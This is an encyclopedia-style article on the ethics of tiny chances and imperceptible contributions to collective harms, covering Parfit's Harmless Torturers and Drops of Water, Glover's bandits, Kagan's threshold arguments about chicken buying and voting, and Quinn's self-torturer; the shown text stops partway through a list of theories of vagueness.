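# The ethics of ignoring small chances and imperceptible contributions to great harms

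## The cases that raise the problem

In moral philosophy, a collective harm is a serious harm that many acts produce together, although no single act seems to make a difference. Air pollution, overfishing and climate change are standard examples, and voting raises the same puzzle about benefits. Philosophers disagree about whether a person does wrong by adding one small contribution to such a harm, and about why. A contribution may carry only a tiny chance of disaster, or its effects may be too small for anyone to notice. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1942–2017) argued that ignoring such chances and effects is a mistake in what he called moral mathematics. Much of the later debate starts from his cases.

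### Torturers, thirsty men and bandits

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described two versions of a torture chamber. In the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim, who begins the day in mild pain. The torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel any single turn, but by the thousandth the pain is severe. The torturers then change their routine, so that each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each switch is still turned a thousand times, and the victims suffer exactly as much as before. Parfit called these torturers the Harmless Torturers, because none of them makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse.

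In the Bad Old Days, the obvious explanation of what was wrong was that each torturer put a victim in agony. No Harmless Torturer does this, yet it is hard to believe that the new routine is any better. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 11*, imagines the torturers on trial, where the prosecutor can no longer argue that any defendant made any victim perceptibly worse off. The cases are fanciful, but the philosopher Jeff McMahan told Edmonds that they are "ubiquitous in various forms in real life". Edmonds gives the examples of leaving a light on and eating meat.

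Parfit's Drops of Water has the same structure, with a benefit in place of a harm. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, in pain from thirst. A thousand helpers can each pour a pint of water into a cart that will go out to the men, who will share the water equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. A man who had drunk nothing might notice that much, so Parfit supposes that a hundred helpers have already poured. Each man will now get at least a tenth of a pint, and a thousandth more is too little to feel. The other nine hundred helpers clearly should still pour, and no hidden medical benefit can explain why, because Parfit stipulates that the water relieves thirst and does nothing else for the men's health.

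The pattern goes back to Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", which has bandits instead of torturers. In the retelling in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), a hundred bandits descend on a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. A week later the bandits are hungry again but now have scruples. They notice that each lunch consists of a hundred beans and that nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes one bean from each plate. The bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm", but all 10,000 beans are gone and the villagers go as hungry as they did the week before.

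Glover concluded that it must be wrong to count each bandit's harm as zero. His Principle of Divisibility applies to harms that come in degrees. Under it, if it takes a hundred acts like mine to cause a detectable harm, I have caused a hundredth of that harm. Each bandit has then done a hundredth of a lunch's worth of harm to each of a hundred people, which adds up to one lunch, the same as in the first raid. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, calls Glover's argument for the principle rather weak because Glover only points to the unpalatable results of rejecting it. That criticism seems fair. The second raid shows that the bandits did something wrong, but someone could accept this and still reject the fractions by holding that each bandit's wrong lay in joining the gang.

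Parfit's unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) gave the name "Glover Pairs" to matched cases like the two raids or the two torture routines. In one case each agent affects one person a lot, in the other each agent affects many people a little, and the total effects are equal. Parfit thought the two cases morally equivalent, but admitted that most people see them differently. Edmonds expresses the natural doubt by asking whether a torturer who takes one victim from no pain to excruciating pain is really doing nothing worse than one who raises the pain of a thousand victims by a single undetectable amount. Part of the doubt may concern blame. Parfit compared a bomber who knowingly kills civilians from above the clouds with a soldier who kills them with a bayonet. He thought the soldier's act was no worse but showed a worse character. It is less clear whether this explains all of the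 doubt.

### Why the cases trouble consequentialists

The problem is most serious for act consequentialism, the view that one ought to do the act with the best outcome. An act consequentialist judges an act by comparing its outcome with what would have happened if one had done something else. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) begins with a case where this comparison works. A factory owner releases poison into a stream, and a girl in a village downstream drinks the water and dies. She would have lived if the owner had disposed of the waste safely, so releasing the poison was wrong.

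Kagan then changes the case so that the poison goes up a tall smokestack and thousands of other factories do the same. The wind scatters each plant's output so thinly that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one plant, but many people breathe in enough from all the plants together to fall ill. Each owner can say, apparently truthfully, that one molecule more or less makes no difference to anyone's health. The effects of polluting now seem no worse than those of not polluting, or slightly better because polluting saves money. This is the inefficacy objection: one act makes no real difference to a collective harm, so its effects give no reason against it.

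This is awkward for consequentialists because only results are at stake. Critics usually complain that consequentialism would permit hurting one person for the greater good, and a consequentialist can reply that the outcome really is better. That reply isn't available for the smokestacks. The pollution seems wrong because its outcome is bad, yet the theory still appears to fail, in Kagan's words, "even in its own favored terrain". People who reject consequentialism face the problem too. Parfit pointed out that on any plausible moral view, we should sometimes try to do what would benefit people most, and that requires some way to count the benefit of a pint in the cart.

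Since people rarely know exactly what their acts will bring about, act consequentialists also need a rule for uncertainty. The usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. In Parfit's example, going west gives a 1 in 4 chance of saving 100 lives and a 3 in 4 chance of saving 20, while going east is certain to save 30. The expected value of going west is 100 × 1/4 + 20 × 3/4 = 40 lives, so one ought to go west. Bad outcomes have negative value, so an act with a 1 in 2 chance of saving twenty lives and a 1 in 5 chance of losing five has an expected value of 10 − 1 = 9 lives. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, explains expected value as a long-run average. A 0.002% chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 20 lives because people who took that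 gamble many times would save an average of 20 lives each time.

The act with the highest expected value can be one that is certain not to have the best outcome. In Parfit's 1988 draft, rising water threatens ten miners who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. Each of the first two gates would save only five lives in expectation, so one ought to close the third, even though one of the others would certainly save all ten. This matters for collective harm because what an agent ought to do on the evidence can differ from what would in fact have been best, so a polluter who learns afterwards that the smoke hurt nobody has not shown that releasing it was all right.

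### Small chances, small effects and surplus acts

"It makes no difference whether I do it" can be true, or seem true, for quite different reasons.

Some contributions will almost certainly have no effect but might do terrible harm. Parfit imagines a nuclear engineer who faces a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, so the expected loss is one life. In collective harms, the small chance often arises because the harm occurs, or jumps in size, only when the number of contributions reaches a threshold. In an election, for example, the pivotal vote is the one that gives a candidate enough votes to win, and voters cannot normally tell in advance whether theirs will be pivotal. Parfit thought that such chances count in full when the stakes are high enough, but some philosophers deny this.

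In the Drops of Water, each pint is certain to give each of a thousand men a thousandth of a pint, so the helper supplies as much water as if he had handed the whole pint to one man. But if relief from thirst has to be felt to count as relief, a thousand shares too small to feel may provide no relief. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on Glover's paper, records his distinction between two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, a sharp line between one outcome and another. Pollution usually has only a discrimination threshold, a limit on how small a difference anyone can detect. Glover thought that people wrongly treat pollution cases as if they were like elections.

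Other cases involve overdetermination, where people do more acts than an effect needs, so that it would have occurred without any one of them. Suppose that the weight of four people on a platform is enough to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, and that five people stand on it. If any one of them stepped off, the lift would still rise, so each makes a difference of zero lives. Harm can also be overdetermined, as when two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed. In Parfit's water cart case, the cart holds a thousand pints and is already full when a latecomer pours in one more, so that a pint spills. The latecomer's pint adds nothing to the water in the cart. It also means that nobody else's pint makes a difference, because if any of the first thousand people had held back, the latecomer would have filled the gap.

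Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, describes a problem closely related to overdetermination. George, a chemist invented by the philosopher Bernard Williams, can take a job developing chemical weapons, and if he refuses, another chemist will do equivalent work. George's research might have a very large impact, and it makes no difference only because someone else would do the work in his place. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption and complains that writers on climate change have not distinguished it from cases of tiny impact, so their critics answer the wrong argument.

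These cases are easy to confuse because one story can fit several of the descriptions. Both Parfit and Kagan write about people who overfish a lake. In Parfit's version, each greedy fisherman is certain to lower every other fisherman's catch by a trivial amount. In Kagan's, nearly every extra fish makes no difference, but one fish too many, nobody knows which, leaves the stock too small to recover, so each fisherman runs a small risk of causing the entire collapse. An argument that works against one fisherman may not apply to the other. How people classify a case can also depend on what they already believe about unfelt effects. As Parfit noted in the 1988 draft, people who ignore such effects must treat the half-empty cart as they would treat the full one, because on their view no single pint makes the outcome better and the good result is overdetermined.

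### Parfit's five mistakes

Parfit thought that people reason badly about these cases in five ways:

1. They credit each member of a group with a share of what the group achieves (the share-of-the-total view).
2. They assume that if an act is right or wrong because of its effects, only the effects of that particular act matter, and never those of a set of acts.
3. They ignore very small chances, even when very many people could be affected or the same chance will arise very many times.
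4. They ignore very small effects on very large numbers of people.
5. They ignore imperceptible effects on very large numbers of people.

Parfit later withdrew the second item. By 1988 he had decided that he was the one mistaken, and that one never needs to appeal to the effects of sets of acts. Other philosophers have disputed the items about small chances and imperceptible effects, but Kagan and Chappell both side with Parfit on shares of the total, even though shares look like a neat solution.

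Suppose that *n* people together cause a total harm *B* for the sake of a smaller total gain *g*. If each person is responsible for an equal share of both, each has done more harm (*B*/*n*) than good (*g*/*n*), and even a strict act consequentialist can condemn every one of them. A Harmless Torturer would be responsible for a thousandth of the suffering of a thousand people, which is equal to one person's agony.

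Parfit objects that the same way of counting leads to people dying. In the First Rescue Mission, a hundred miners will drown unless four people stand on the platform that raises the lift. Four others are ready to go, so you are not needed, and you could instead save ten people elsewhere on your own. In the Second Rescue Mission, there are only three others, so the miners will die without you, but you could instead save fifty people elsewhere.

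| | Your share of the lives saved | Lives saved in total |
|---|---|---|
| First mission: you join | 20 | 100 |
| First mission: you go elsewhere | 10 | 110 |
| Second mission: you join | 25 | 100 |
| Second mission: you go elsewhere | 50 | 50 |

Someone who maximises their own share joins the first mission, and ten people die needlessly. They also abandon the second mission, and as a result fifty fewer people are saved.

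One can try to patch the view by also counting how your arrival changes the other rescuers' shares. In the first mission, it cuts each of the other four shares from 25 lives to 20. Those four losses of five cancel your own twenty, so your contribution is zero, which is right. In the second, it raises each of the other three shares from nothing to 25. Adding that 75 to your own 25 gives a hundred, which is also right. But each of the four rescuers in the second mission now counts as saving all hundred miners, so these numbers are no longer shares. The patched view measures how many more people live if you go than if you stay away. Parfit advises asking that directly, by comparing all the benefits and losses that would follow from each act open to you and ignoring how many other people also helped to cause them.

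This objection does not undermine Glover's bandit example. When every contribution adds the same amount of harm, the average effect (the total harm divided by the number of contributions) equals the difference each contribution makes, so dividing by a hundred is legitimate. Glover limited his principle to harms that come in degrees, which excludes a lift that either rises or stays down. But the division gives the right answer about the bandits only if each missing bean made someone's lunch slightly worse, which the bandits deny.

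So a Harmless Torturer cannot settle whether pressing the button was wrong by working out a share of the total harm. The torturer has to ask what would have been different without that one press. It seems that a thousand switches would have stood one notch lower and no victim would have noticed. The victims might still have suffered slightly less. Or the press may have been wrong because of the other presses it was combined with, although in that case a lone torturer who gives one turn to victims already in pain from natural causes may do nothing wrong. Or taking part may be wrong whatever it changes. Some will say that the effects of one press give no reason against it. All these answers are compatible with the view that the torturers together did something terrible. They differ on what, if anything, makes each torturer's contribution wrong.

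## The view that small chances count in full

On one view, a chance of harm keeps its full weight in an act's expected value, however small the chance is. People often treat a small enough chance as no chance at all. The third of the five mistakes Parfit identified is to do this when the stakes are high or the chance recurs often. The argument began as a two-page letter about voting, and Kagan later applied it to collective harms such as factory farming.

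### The engineer and the reactors

In *Correspondence*, a letter to *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, Parfit (1981) replied to two recent essays, one by Frank Miller and Rolf Sartorius and the other by Allen Buchanan. All three writers claimed that act utilitarians, who judge acts by the well-being they can be expected to produce, should ignore very tiny chances. If so, an act utilitarian has no reason to vote, support a revolutionary movement or contribute to many other public goods, since one person's contribution will almost certainly change nothing.

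Parfit agreed that a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person may not be worth thinking about. But he asked whether a nuclear engineer would be irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people. Most people believe that the engineer should think about it. The probability is the same in both cases, so a chance can't be negligible just because it is small. The chance of killing one person seems negligible because the expected loss is only a millionth of a life.

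In the letter, Parfit left it to opponents to show that the common belief about the engineer is wrong. An opponent might say that the thought of a million deaths overwhelms people's judgement of the odds. By 1984, he had added an argument that does not depend on anyone's reaction to a single small chance. Suppose that engineers ignore every chance at or below one in a million, and that a reactor has many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing and causing a catastrophe on any given day. With enough reactors, there would be a catastrophe fairly soon.

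If there are 100 reactors with 1,000 such parts each, the one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe arises 100,000 times a day. Assuming that the parts fail independently, the probability of getting through one day safely is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. The probability of getting through ten days safely is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37%. A catastrophe is therefore about 63% likely within ten days, and about 95% likely within thirty. Even a single such reactor would more likely than not cause a catastrophe within two years.

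The same problem arises with a lower cut-off. If engineers ignore chances of one in a billion and such a chance arises a billion times, the probability of disaster is again about 63%. This is a strong argument against applying any fixed cut-off to one component after another. It is a weaker argument against ever ignoring a chance, because some chances are so small that people could never take them often enough for disaster to become likely. A defender of cut-offs could also apply them to the total risk from all the reactors, which raises the separate question of whether to judge risks individually or together.

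Parfit concluded that one should not ignore any chance, however small, when the stakes are very high or when people will take the chance very many times. Otherwise, he conceded, "We can usually ignore a very small chance."

These two conditions matter for different reasons. Higher stakes increase the expected harm of each act, but repetition does not. A valve with a one-in-a-million chance of failing today carries the same expected harm whether it is the only such valve or one of 100,000. Repetition matters because a single decision, such as the choice of a valve design, can determine thousands of chances, and the designer has to consider their total expected harm. The same reasoning explains the concession. A driver who ignores a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone on a trip leaves out a loss too small to affect most decisions, but a delivery firm that sends out a million drivers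 a day at that risk should expect about one death a day.

### Parfit's voting sum

The letter's main example was voting, and Parfit credited the reasoning to Brian Barry's 1965 book *Political Argument*. Parfit called the two candidates for US president Superior and Inferior, because electing Superior would produce a greater total of benefits minus burdens, though some people would lose out. He used an estimate by the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook that one vote has about a one in 100 million chance of making a difference. In the 1984 version, he specified that this was the chance for a voter in a large state that might go either way.

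Let *b* be the average net benefit of Superior's victory to each of 200 million Americans, and let *c* be the cost of voting, including any cost to other people. The expected value of voting is then

(*b* × 200,000,000) ÷ 100,000,000 − *c* = 2*b* − *c*.

This is positive whenever *b* is more than half of *c*. If voting takes twenty dollars' worth of someone's time, it is worth doing as long as Superior's victory would be worth more than ten dollars to the average American. Parfit thought only someone "pretty cynical" would doubt this.

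This calculation gives a selfish person no reason to vote. A voter who would personally gain $500 from Superior's victory has an expected gain of $500 divided by 100 million, which is far less than a cent. The result is positive only because the calculation includes the possible benefit to 200 million people. A larger electorate need not weaken the case for voting, because although each vote is less likely to matter, more people stand to gain if it does.

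Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, makes a correction that Parfit's calculation may need, because a vote can change the outcome by either breaking or creating a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, breaking a tie raises Superior's chance of winning from a half to one, and creating a tie raises it from zero to a half. Either way, the vote is worth only half the difference between the candidates. If the chance of breaking or creating a tie is one in 100 million, the expected value of voting is therefore *b* − *c*, which is positive only if Superior's victory is worth more than twenty dollars per person. That is still a low threshold for many elections. Barnett notes that the US government raises about $10,000 per citizen in tax each year, so a president who spent it 5% more efficiently would be worth $500 to each citizen.

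The expected value of voting can also be negative. Suppose the chance in a safe state is one in ten billion. Even without Barnett's correction, the expected value is then 0.02*b* − *c*, so electing the better candidate must be worth more than $1,000 per person to justify a vote that costs $20. There is also no reason to vote if the two candidates would do equally well. Parfit claimed only that the expected effects of voting can often justify it, which was enough to answer writers who thought the chance was too small to count.

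### From votes to chickens

The nuclear engineer faces a small chance because a part might fail, while a voter faces one because nobody knows exactly how other people will vote. Kagan argued that many collective harms are like elections in this respect. Most contributions make no difference and a few make a very large one, though it may seem that none makes any. Since contributors can't tell which kind theirs will be, each takes a small risk of doing great harm.

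Kagan's main example is buying a chicken. He assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than a person gains by eating it instead of a vegetarian meal. Suppose that chickens come in crates of 25 and a butcher orders another crate only after selling 25. A customer then has a 24 in 25 chance of making no difference and a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected number of additional chickens that suffer is 25 × 1/25, or one.

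The customer does not need to know the size of the crate to work out the expected effect of a purchase. If every *T*th purchase triggers an order for another *T* chickens, each purchase adds an expected *T* × 1/*T* chickens to the butcher's orders, which is one chicken whether *T* is 25 or 1,000. Kagan thought that the number of purchases needed to trigger an order would roughly match the number of chickens ordered, because a butcher who regularly ordered fewer chickens than customers bought would run out, and if he regularly ordered more, unsold birds would pile up and rot.

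Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) point out in *Counting Your Chickens* that Peter Singer in 1980 and Alastair Norcross in 2004 had already appealed to expected consequences in this way. In *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, Norcross (2004) supposes that each person eats 25 chickens a year and that the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 people have given up chicken altogether. He says that 10,000 is a guess and that his argument doesn't depend on it. Each new vegetarian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 chickens a year, which has the same expected value as sparing 25 a year for certain. If the industry were less responsive, each person's chance would be smaller, but each cut in production would be larger.

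Norcross adds that someone who does not complete a group of 10,000 still brings the next cut forward. Suppose one person a day gives up chicken. An extra vegetarian makes every later cut happen a day sooner, each time sparing a day's worth of the 250,000 chickens, or about 685 birds. Cuts come every 10,000 days, or about 27 years, so the average is again 25 chickens a year. In this version the extra vegetarian is sure to make a difference, provided enough others follow. If fewer than 10,000 people will ever give up chicken, nobody's decision makes a difference to the industry.

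Kagan first describes the butcher's shop as if only the 25th customer makes a difference, a mistake he goes on to correct. If exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, the first customer makes as much difference as the last, because the butcher would not have ordered another crate if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy chickens, none of them makes a difference, not even the customer who bought the 50th, because without that customer there would still have been 66 sales and the butcher would still have ordered two crates. A customer makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25. Someone who doesn't know how many others will come should put the chance of this at 1 in 25, so the expected harm of buying a chicken is still the harm to one chicken.

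Kagan's reasoning differs from the share-of-the-total view, although this result can look similar. The 1 in 25 in his calculation is the probability that one act makes the whole difference, so it changes with the evidence. Kagan imagines a call from the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove that the butcher orders chickens in batches of 25 and that exactly 66 other chickens will sell today. A 67th purchase would then certainly not affect the butcher's order. Kagan accepts that consequentialists would have no objection to that purchase, leaving aside any influence on other people. Under the share-of-the-total view, the customer would still be responsible for 1/67 of the suffering.

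### The probability of being pivotal

The voting and chicken examples are both instances of a general formula. Suppose that a harm of size *H* occurs if at least *k* people contribute. One person's contribution is pivotal only if exactly *k* − 1 others contribute. With fewer, the harm does not occur even with the extra contribution, and with more, it occurs anyway. So

expected harm of contributing = *H* × P(exactly *k* − 1 others contribute).

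This assumes that one person's choice does not influence anyone else's. If it does, the effects of that influence have to be added.

Suppose there are *n* people, and each thinks every number of other contributors from 0 to *n* − 1 is equally likely. Only one of these *n* possibilities makes the act pivotal, so the probability is 1/*n* and the expected harm is *H*/*n*. That is the average effect of a contribution when everyone contributes. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the expected harm can be very different. Imagine 1,000 factory owners whose pollution will kill 500 people if at least 600 of them pollute. If all 1,000 pollute, the average effect is half a death each.

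| What an owner knows about the other 999 | Chance that exactly 599 pollute | Expected deaths from one more polluter |
|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 999 is equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 |
| At least 900 will pollute | 0 | 0 |
| Any number from 590 to 609 is equally likely | 1 in 20 | 25 |
| Exactly 599 will pollute | 1 | 500 |

An owner who knows that at least 900 others will pollute is in the same position as the 67th chicken buyer. An owner who knows that the total will be close to 600 has a much stronger reason to stop than the average effect would suggest.

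Not knowing where the threshold is can have the same effect as not knowing what other people will do. Suppose an owner knows how many others will pollute but thinks the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. The chance that one more polluter will reach it is again 1 in 1,000. In Kagan's fishing village, for instance, everyone might know how many fish the others have taken, but nobody knows which fish will be one too many.

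Real harms often have many thresholds. Isaacs and colleagues give a more general formula for these cases. Let *F*(*m*) be the total harm to expect if *m* people contribute. The extra harm from one more contribution is *F*(*m* + 1) − *F*(*m*), and its expected value is the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the probability that exactly *m* others contribute. If every *m* from 0 to *n* − 1 is equally likely, each difference is multiplied by 1/*n*:

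(1/*n*) × [(*F*(1) − *F*(0)) + (*F*(2) − *F*(1)) + … + (*F*(*n*) − *F*(*n* − 1))].

Every term inside the square brackets cancels except *F*(*n*) and *F*(0), which leaves (*F*(*n*) − *F*(0))/*n*. This is the average effect, however many thresholds there are and wherever they lie.

Isaacs and colleagues point out that Kagan's conclusion depends on what the buyer can reasonably believe about other people's purchases, as well as on the existence of thresholds. In the butcher's shop, the buyer only has to assume that the day's sales are no more likely to be an exact multiple of 25 than to be one over, two over and so on. That is reasonable in a busy shop, and it doesn't require every total to be equally likely. A seller who keeps a large surplus of stock can make a purchase much less likely to trigger an order, and whether real supply chains work like that is an empirical question.

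The chance of a tied election depends heavily on what we assume about how people vote. Suppose that 500,000 other people are voting. If every split of their votes is equally likely, the chance of an exact tie is 1 in 500,001. If each of them votes as if by tossing a fair coin, the votes will almost certainly divide close to half and half, and a tie is hundreds of times more likely. The standard approximation, √(2/(π*n*)), where *n* is the number of other voters, puts the chance at about 1 in 890, although Barnett gives a more cautious figure of about 1 in 1,250.

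A small change to the coin-toss model makes a tie all but impossible. Barnett discusses an example from the philosopher Jason Brennan, in which about 122 million people vote and each has a 50.5% probability of supporting a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion. The expected value of one vote for that candidate is $4.77 × 10^−2650, because the candidate should lead by about 1.2 million votes and chance alone would typically move the lead by only about 11,000. But this assumes that the voter knows the 50.5% figure exactly. If the voter instead thinks that any figure from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the chance of a tie among *n* other voters (where *n* is even) rises to 1/(*n* + 1). Real voters' knowledge falls between these two cases. Ord (2023) argues in *Casting the Decisive Vote* that the chance can't be much below one in the number of voters unless the result is a foregone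 conclusion.

### Weighing the risk against the benefits

Someone who counts small chances in full can still think it right to take many of them. The nuclear engineer's risk, for example, amounts to one expected death. If the money needed to remove the risk would certainly save five lives elsewhere, the engineer should leave the risk in place and save the five. Similarly, Kagan's calculation counts against buying a chicken only because he assumes that the chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it. If the pleasure were greater, the same calculation would favour buying the chicken.

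People already weigh some small risks this way. Norcross points out that the chance of a particular plane needing its oxygen masks, life jackets or emergency exits to save anyone in a given week is far below 1 in 10,000. Yet people would be outraged if an airline knowingly flew the plane for a week with none of them working, since the precautions cost little compared with the lives at risk. This is good evidence that 1 in 10,000 is not too small to matter, although it doesn't show that people would or should treat one in a trillion the same way.

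Kagan acknowledges that it may seem odd to condemn an act that will probably turn out well, since most people who buy a chicken enjoy their dinner without causing any additional suffering. He says he is assuming that consequentialists should condemn acts with negative expected value. Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, argues more generally that it can be wrong to choose the option that will probably turn out best, because that option may carry a slight risk of catastrophe.

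The most important assumption is that probability and harm trade off exactly. Isaacs and colleagues explicitly suppose that there is as much moral reason to avoid a 1% chance of making 100 chickens suffer as to avoid certainly making one suffer. Chappell makes the same assumption about people, treating a 0.002% chance of a million deaths as no more acceptable than twenty certain deaths. Anyone who accepts such trades at every probability, however low, must also accept fanaticism. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* explains that, on this view, a tiny enough chance of trillions of blissful lives can be better than certainly saving one life. Someone who finds that unbelievable might reject exact trade-offs for extremely small probabilities and still accept them for chances like one in a million.

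The view that small chances count in full applies only where there is some chance of a difference that matters. Parfit noted in the letter that it is plausible, though he thought it mistaken, to say that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, whereas it is not plausible to say that a tiny chance is no chance. A Harmless Torturer could therefore accept everything Parfit says about the nuclear engineer and still deny doing any harm. If one more turn of the switch cannot make anyone's pain worse, the expected harm to each of the thousand victims is zero, and so is the total.

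## The view that an imperceptible harm is still a harm

A Harmless Torturer who argues that one turn of a switch cannot make anyone's pain worse makes the last of Parfit's five mistakes, which is to ignore imperceptible effects on very large numbers of people. Parfit answered that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because what is bad about pain seems to be how it feels. Since 1984, philosophers have disputed whether they have to accept Parfit's claim, and whether they can still condemn the torturers if they reject it.

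### Three claims that cannot all be true

Parfit argued from the Drops of Water. Once a hundred helpers have poured, the next pint brings each wounded man's share to 0.101 of a pint. When the remaining 899 helpers have poured too, each man's share is a whole pint. Three claims about the men's thirst all seem true:

- Nobody's pain can become better or worse by an amount too small to notice.
- "At least as bad as" is transitive for pains, so if pain A is at least as bad as pain B, and B is at least as bad as C, then A is at least as bad as C.
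- A very thirsty man is in less pain after drinking a whole pint than after drinking a tenth of one.

No man can notice the difference that one more pint in the cart makes to him. If his pain cannot change without his noticing, it is at least as bad with 102 pints as with 101. The same holds for each added pint up to 1,000. By transitivity, his pain with 1,000 pints is at least as bad as with 101. The extra water has then done him no good, which is absurd.

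Since the water plainly helps, either pain can change unnoticed or transitivity fails. Parfit accepted that pain can change unnoticed. He held that a pain is worse if the person minds it more or has a stronger desire for it to stop, and that someone can mind a pain slightly less without being able to tell. A man who reports that no pint made his pain any less bad must be wrong about at least one of them. Parfit added that this makes the case against the Harmless Torturers simple, because each of them inflicts a great deal of suffering, spread over a thousand people.

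The argument shows only that at least one of the 899 pints relieves some thirst. Most of the others might do nothing. But together they raise each of the thousand men's shares from about a tenth of a pint to a whole pint, so the average pint does slightly more good than raising one man's share by that much. A helper who doesn't know how full the cart is can expect his own pint to do about as much good as the average.

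Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agreed that people should not ignore imperceptible effects but thought Parfit's reasons were poor. She asked how anyone could know that comparisons of pain are transitive if people can be wrong about their own pains. This seems to confuse knowing that a relation is transitive with knowing how particular things compare. We know that "at least as tall as" is transitive without being able to measure every height. But a person's height doesn't depend on what anyone thinks it is, and it is less obvious that the same is true of pain.

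She also thought that Parfit had kept his argument simple by using odd examples, in which pain is the only harm and an act either harms someone or doesn't. She proposed accepting that pain cannot change unnoticed and counting an increased risk as a harm. She cites a US government estimate that one rad of radiation causes about 0.0002 cancers per person exposed. Nobody feels one rad, but giving 5,000 people one rad each adds one expected cancer. Similarly, a torturer who causes no felt pain might still move the victim closer to the point at which the next jolt hurts.

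This works well for radiation and smokestacks, where an unfelt change in someone's cells can lead to an obviously bad disease. It works less well for the torturers, because a turn of the switch can bring the victim closer to worse pain only if some later turn makes the pain worse, and the torturers say that no turn does. Shrader-Frechette allowed that transitivity might stay in doubt for a few words such as "red" and "painful", and thought little would be lost, but the dispute here is about pain.

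### The self-torturer

In 1990 the American philosopher Warren Quinn described a case with the same structure but only one person. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between any two neighbouring settings. Each week he can stay at his current setting or receive $10,000 to go up by one, but he can never go back down. Every week it seems sensible to go up. By the end he has about $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

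Neither other people's actions nor a large number of victims can explain this case. The payments also let us measure the unfelt differences in money. Suppose money keeps the same value for the man however much he has. If the pain at 1,000 is worse for him than losing $10 million, then the pain added by the average step is worse for him than losing $10,000. Someone who follows Parfit has to say that a difference the man cannot feel can be that bad. The alternative is that his preferences are circular, because he prefers each setting with its payment to the one before it, yet prefers the first to the last. Quinn took this second view. He thought the man should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though going one step further will look better when he gets there.

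Quinn's advice to the self-torturer doesn't transfer easily to collective harms. The self-torturer benefits from his own restraint if he stops in time, but a polluter who stops may gain nothing, because thousands of others can carry on. Still, the self-torturer's case makes it harder to think that the puzzle is only about sharing out responsibility.

### Must the victim's answer change?

Kagan shared the doubt about unfelt pain. In his version of the torture case, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine connected to a single victim, who starts with no pain. Flipping a switch raises the current and may make the victim's neurons fire faster, but Kagan could not see why this would matter if the victim felt no worse. He therefore tried to condemn the torturers without appealing to unfelt pain, arguing that a series from no pain to agony must contain a step the victim can perceive.

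With no switches on, the victim answers "no" when asked whether he is in pain. If no single switch made a perceptible difference, he would still answer "no" with one switch on, with two on, and so on up to a thousand. But with all thousand on, he is in agony and answers "yes". His answer must therefore change somewhere in the series, and Kagan took this to mean that the victim feels a difference there.

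The change could be as slight as the victim sounding a little less sure, or reporting mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. He might also miss the change when he compares two neighbouring states but detect it when he compares each with an earlier state. For example, state 66 might feel like state 0 when state 67 does not. Kagan concluded that every collective harm of this kind is a threshold case, so a torturer who doesn't know which switches matter risks making the pain worse.

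If Kagan is right, Parfit's original torturers can't plausibly claim to be harmless, because each of them turns up a thousand machines at once. Suppose each victim's pain gets worse at ten of the thousand turns of their machine, and that these fall at random, independently for each victim. Each torturer then hurts ten people on average, and the chance that a given torturer hurts nobody is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

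The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied to Kagan in 2011. Barnett (2018), in *No Free Lunch*, explains that her reply depends on whether Kagan's argument needs the victim's answers. If it does, Kagan must assume that a change in what the victim says always reflects a change in what he feels. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, adds that a victim who can only say "yes" or "no" has to switch answers at some point, even if his experience never changes abruptly.

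Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy had already proposed a more careful test in 1997, which Hedden (2020) describes in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*. The victim can try every setting as often as he likes, even infinitely often, and describe each one in his own words. Chance variation in his answers should then average out, and two neighbouring settings must still produce different patterns of description. But Hedden points out that something other than the feeling, such as tissue damage, could affect what the victim says. Two states can also feel different without either being more painful.

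If Kagan leaves out the answers, the argument is that one switch never takes the victim from no pain to pain, so a thousand switches can't either. This has the form of the sorites paradox. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), one grain of wheat does not make a heap, and no single grain seems able to turn what isn't a heap into a heap, so no number of grains ever makes one. Most people do not conclude that a particular grain makes the heap. Nefsky objected that Kagan had treated a famous paradox as a straightforward proof, but she did not show that his conclusion was false.

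Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, asked what the main theories of vagueness imply about it:

- On the epistemic view, vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know, so there is an exact switch at which the pain begins.
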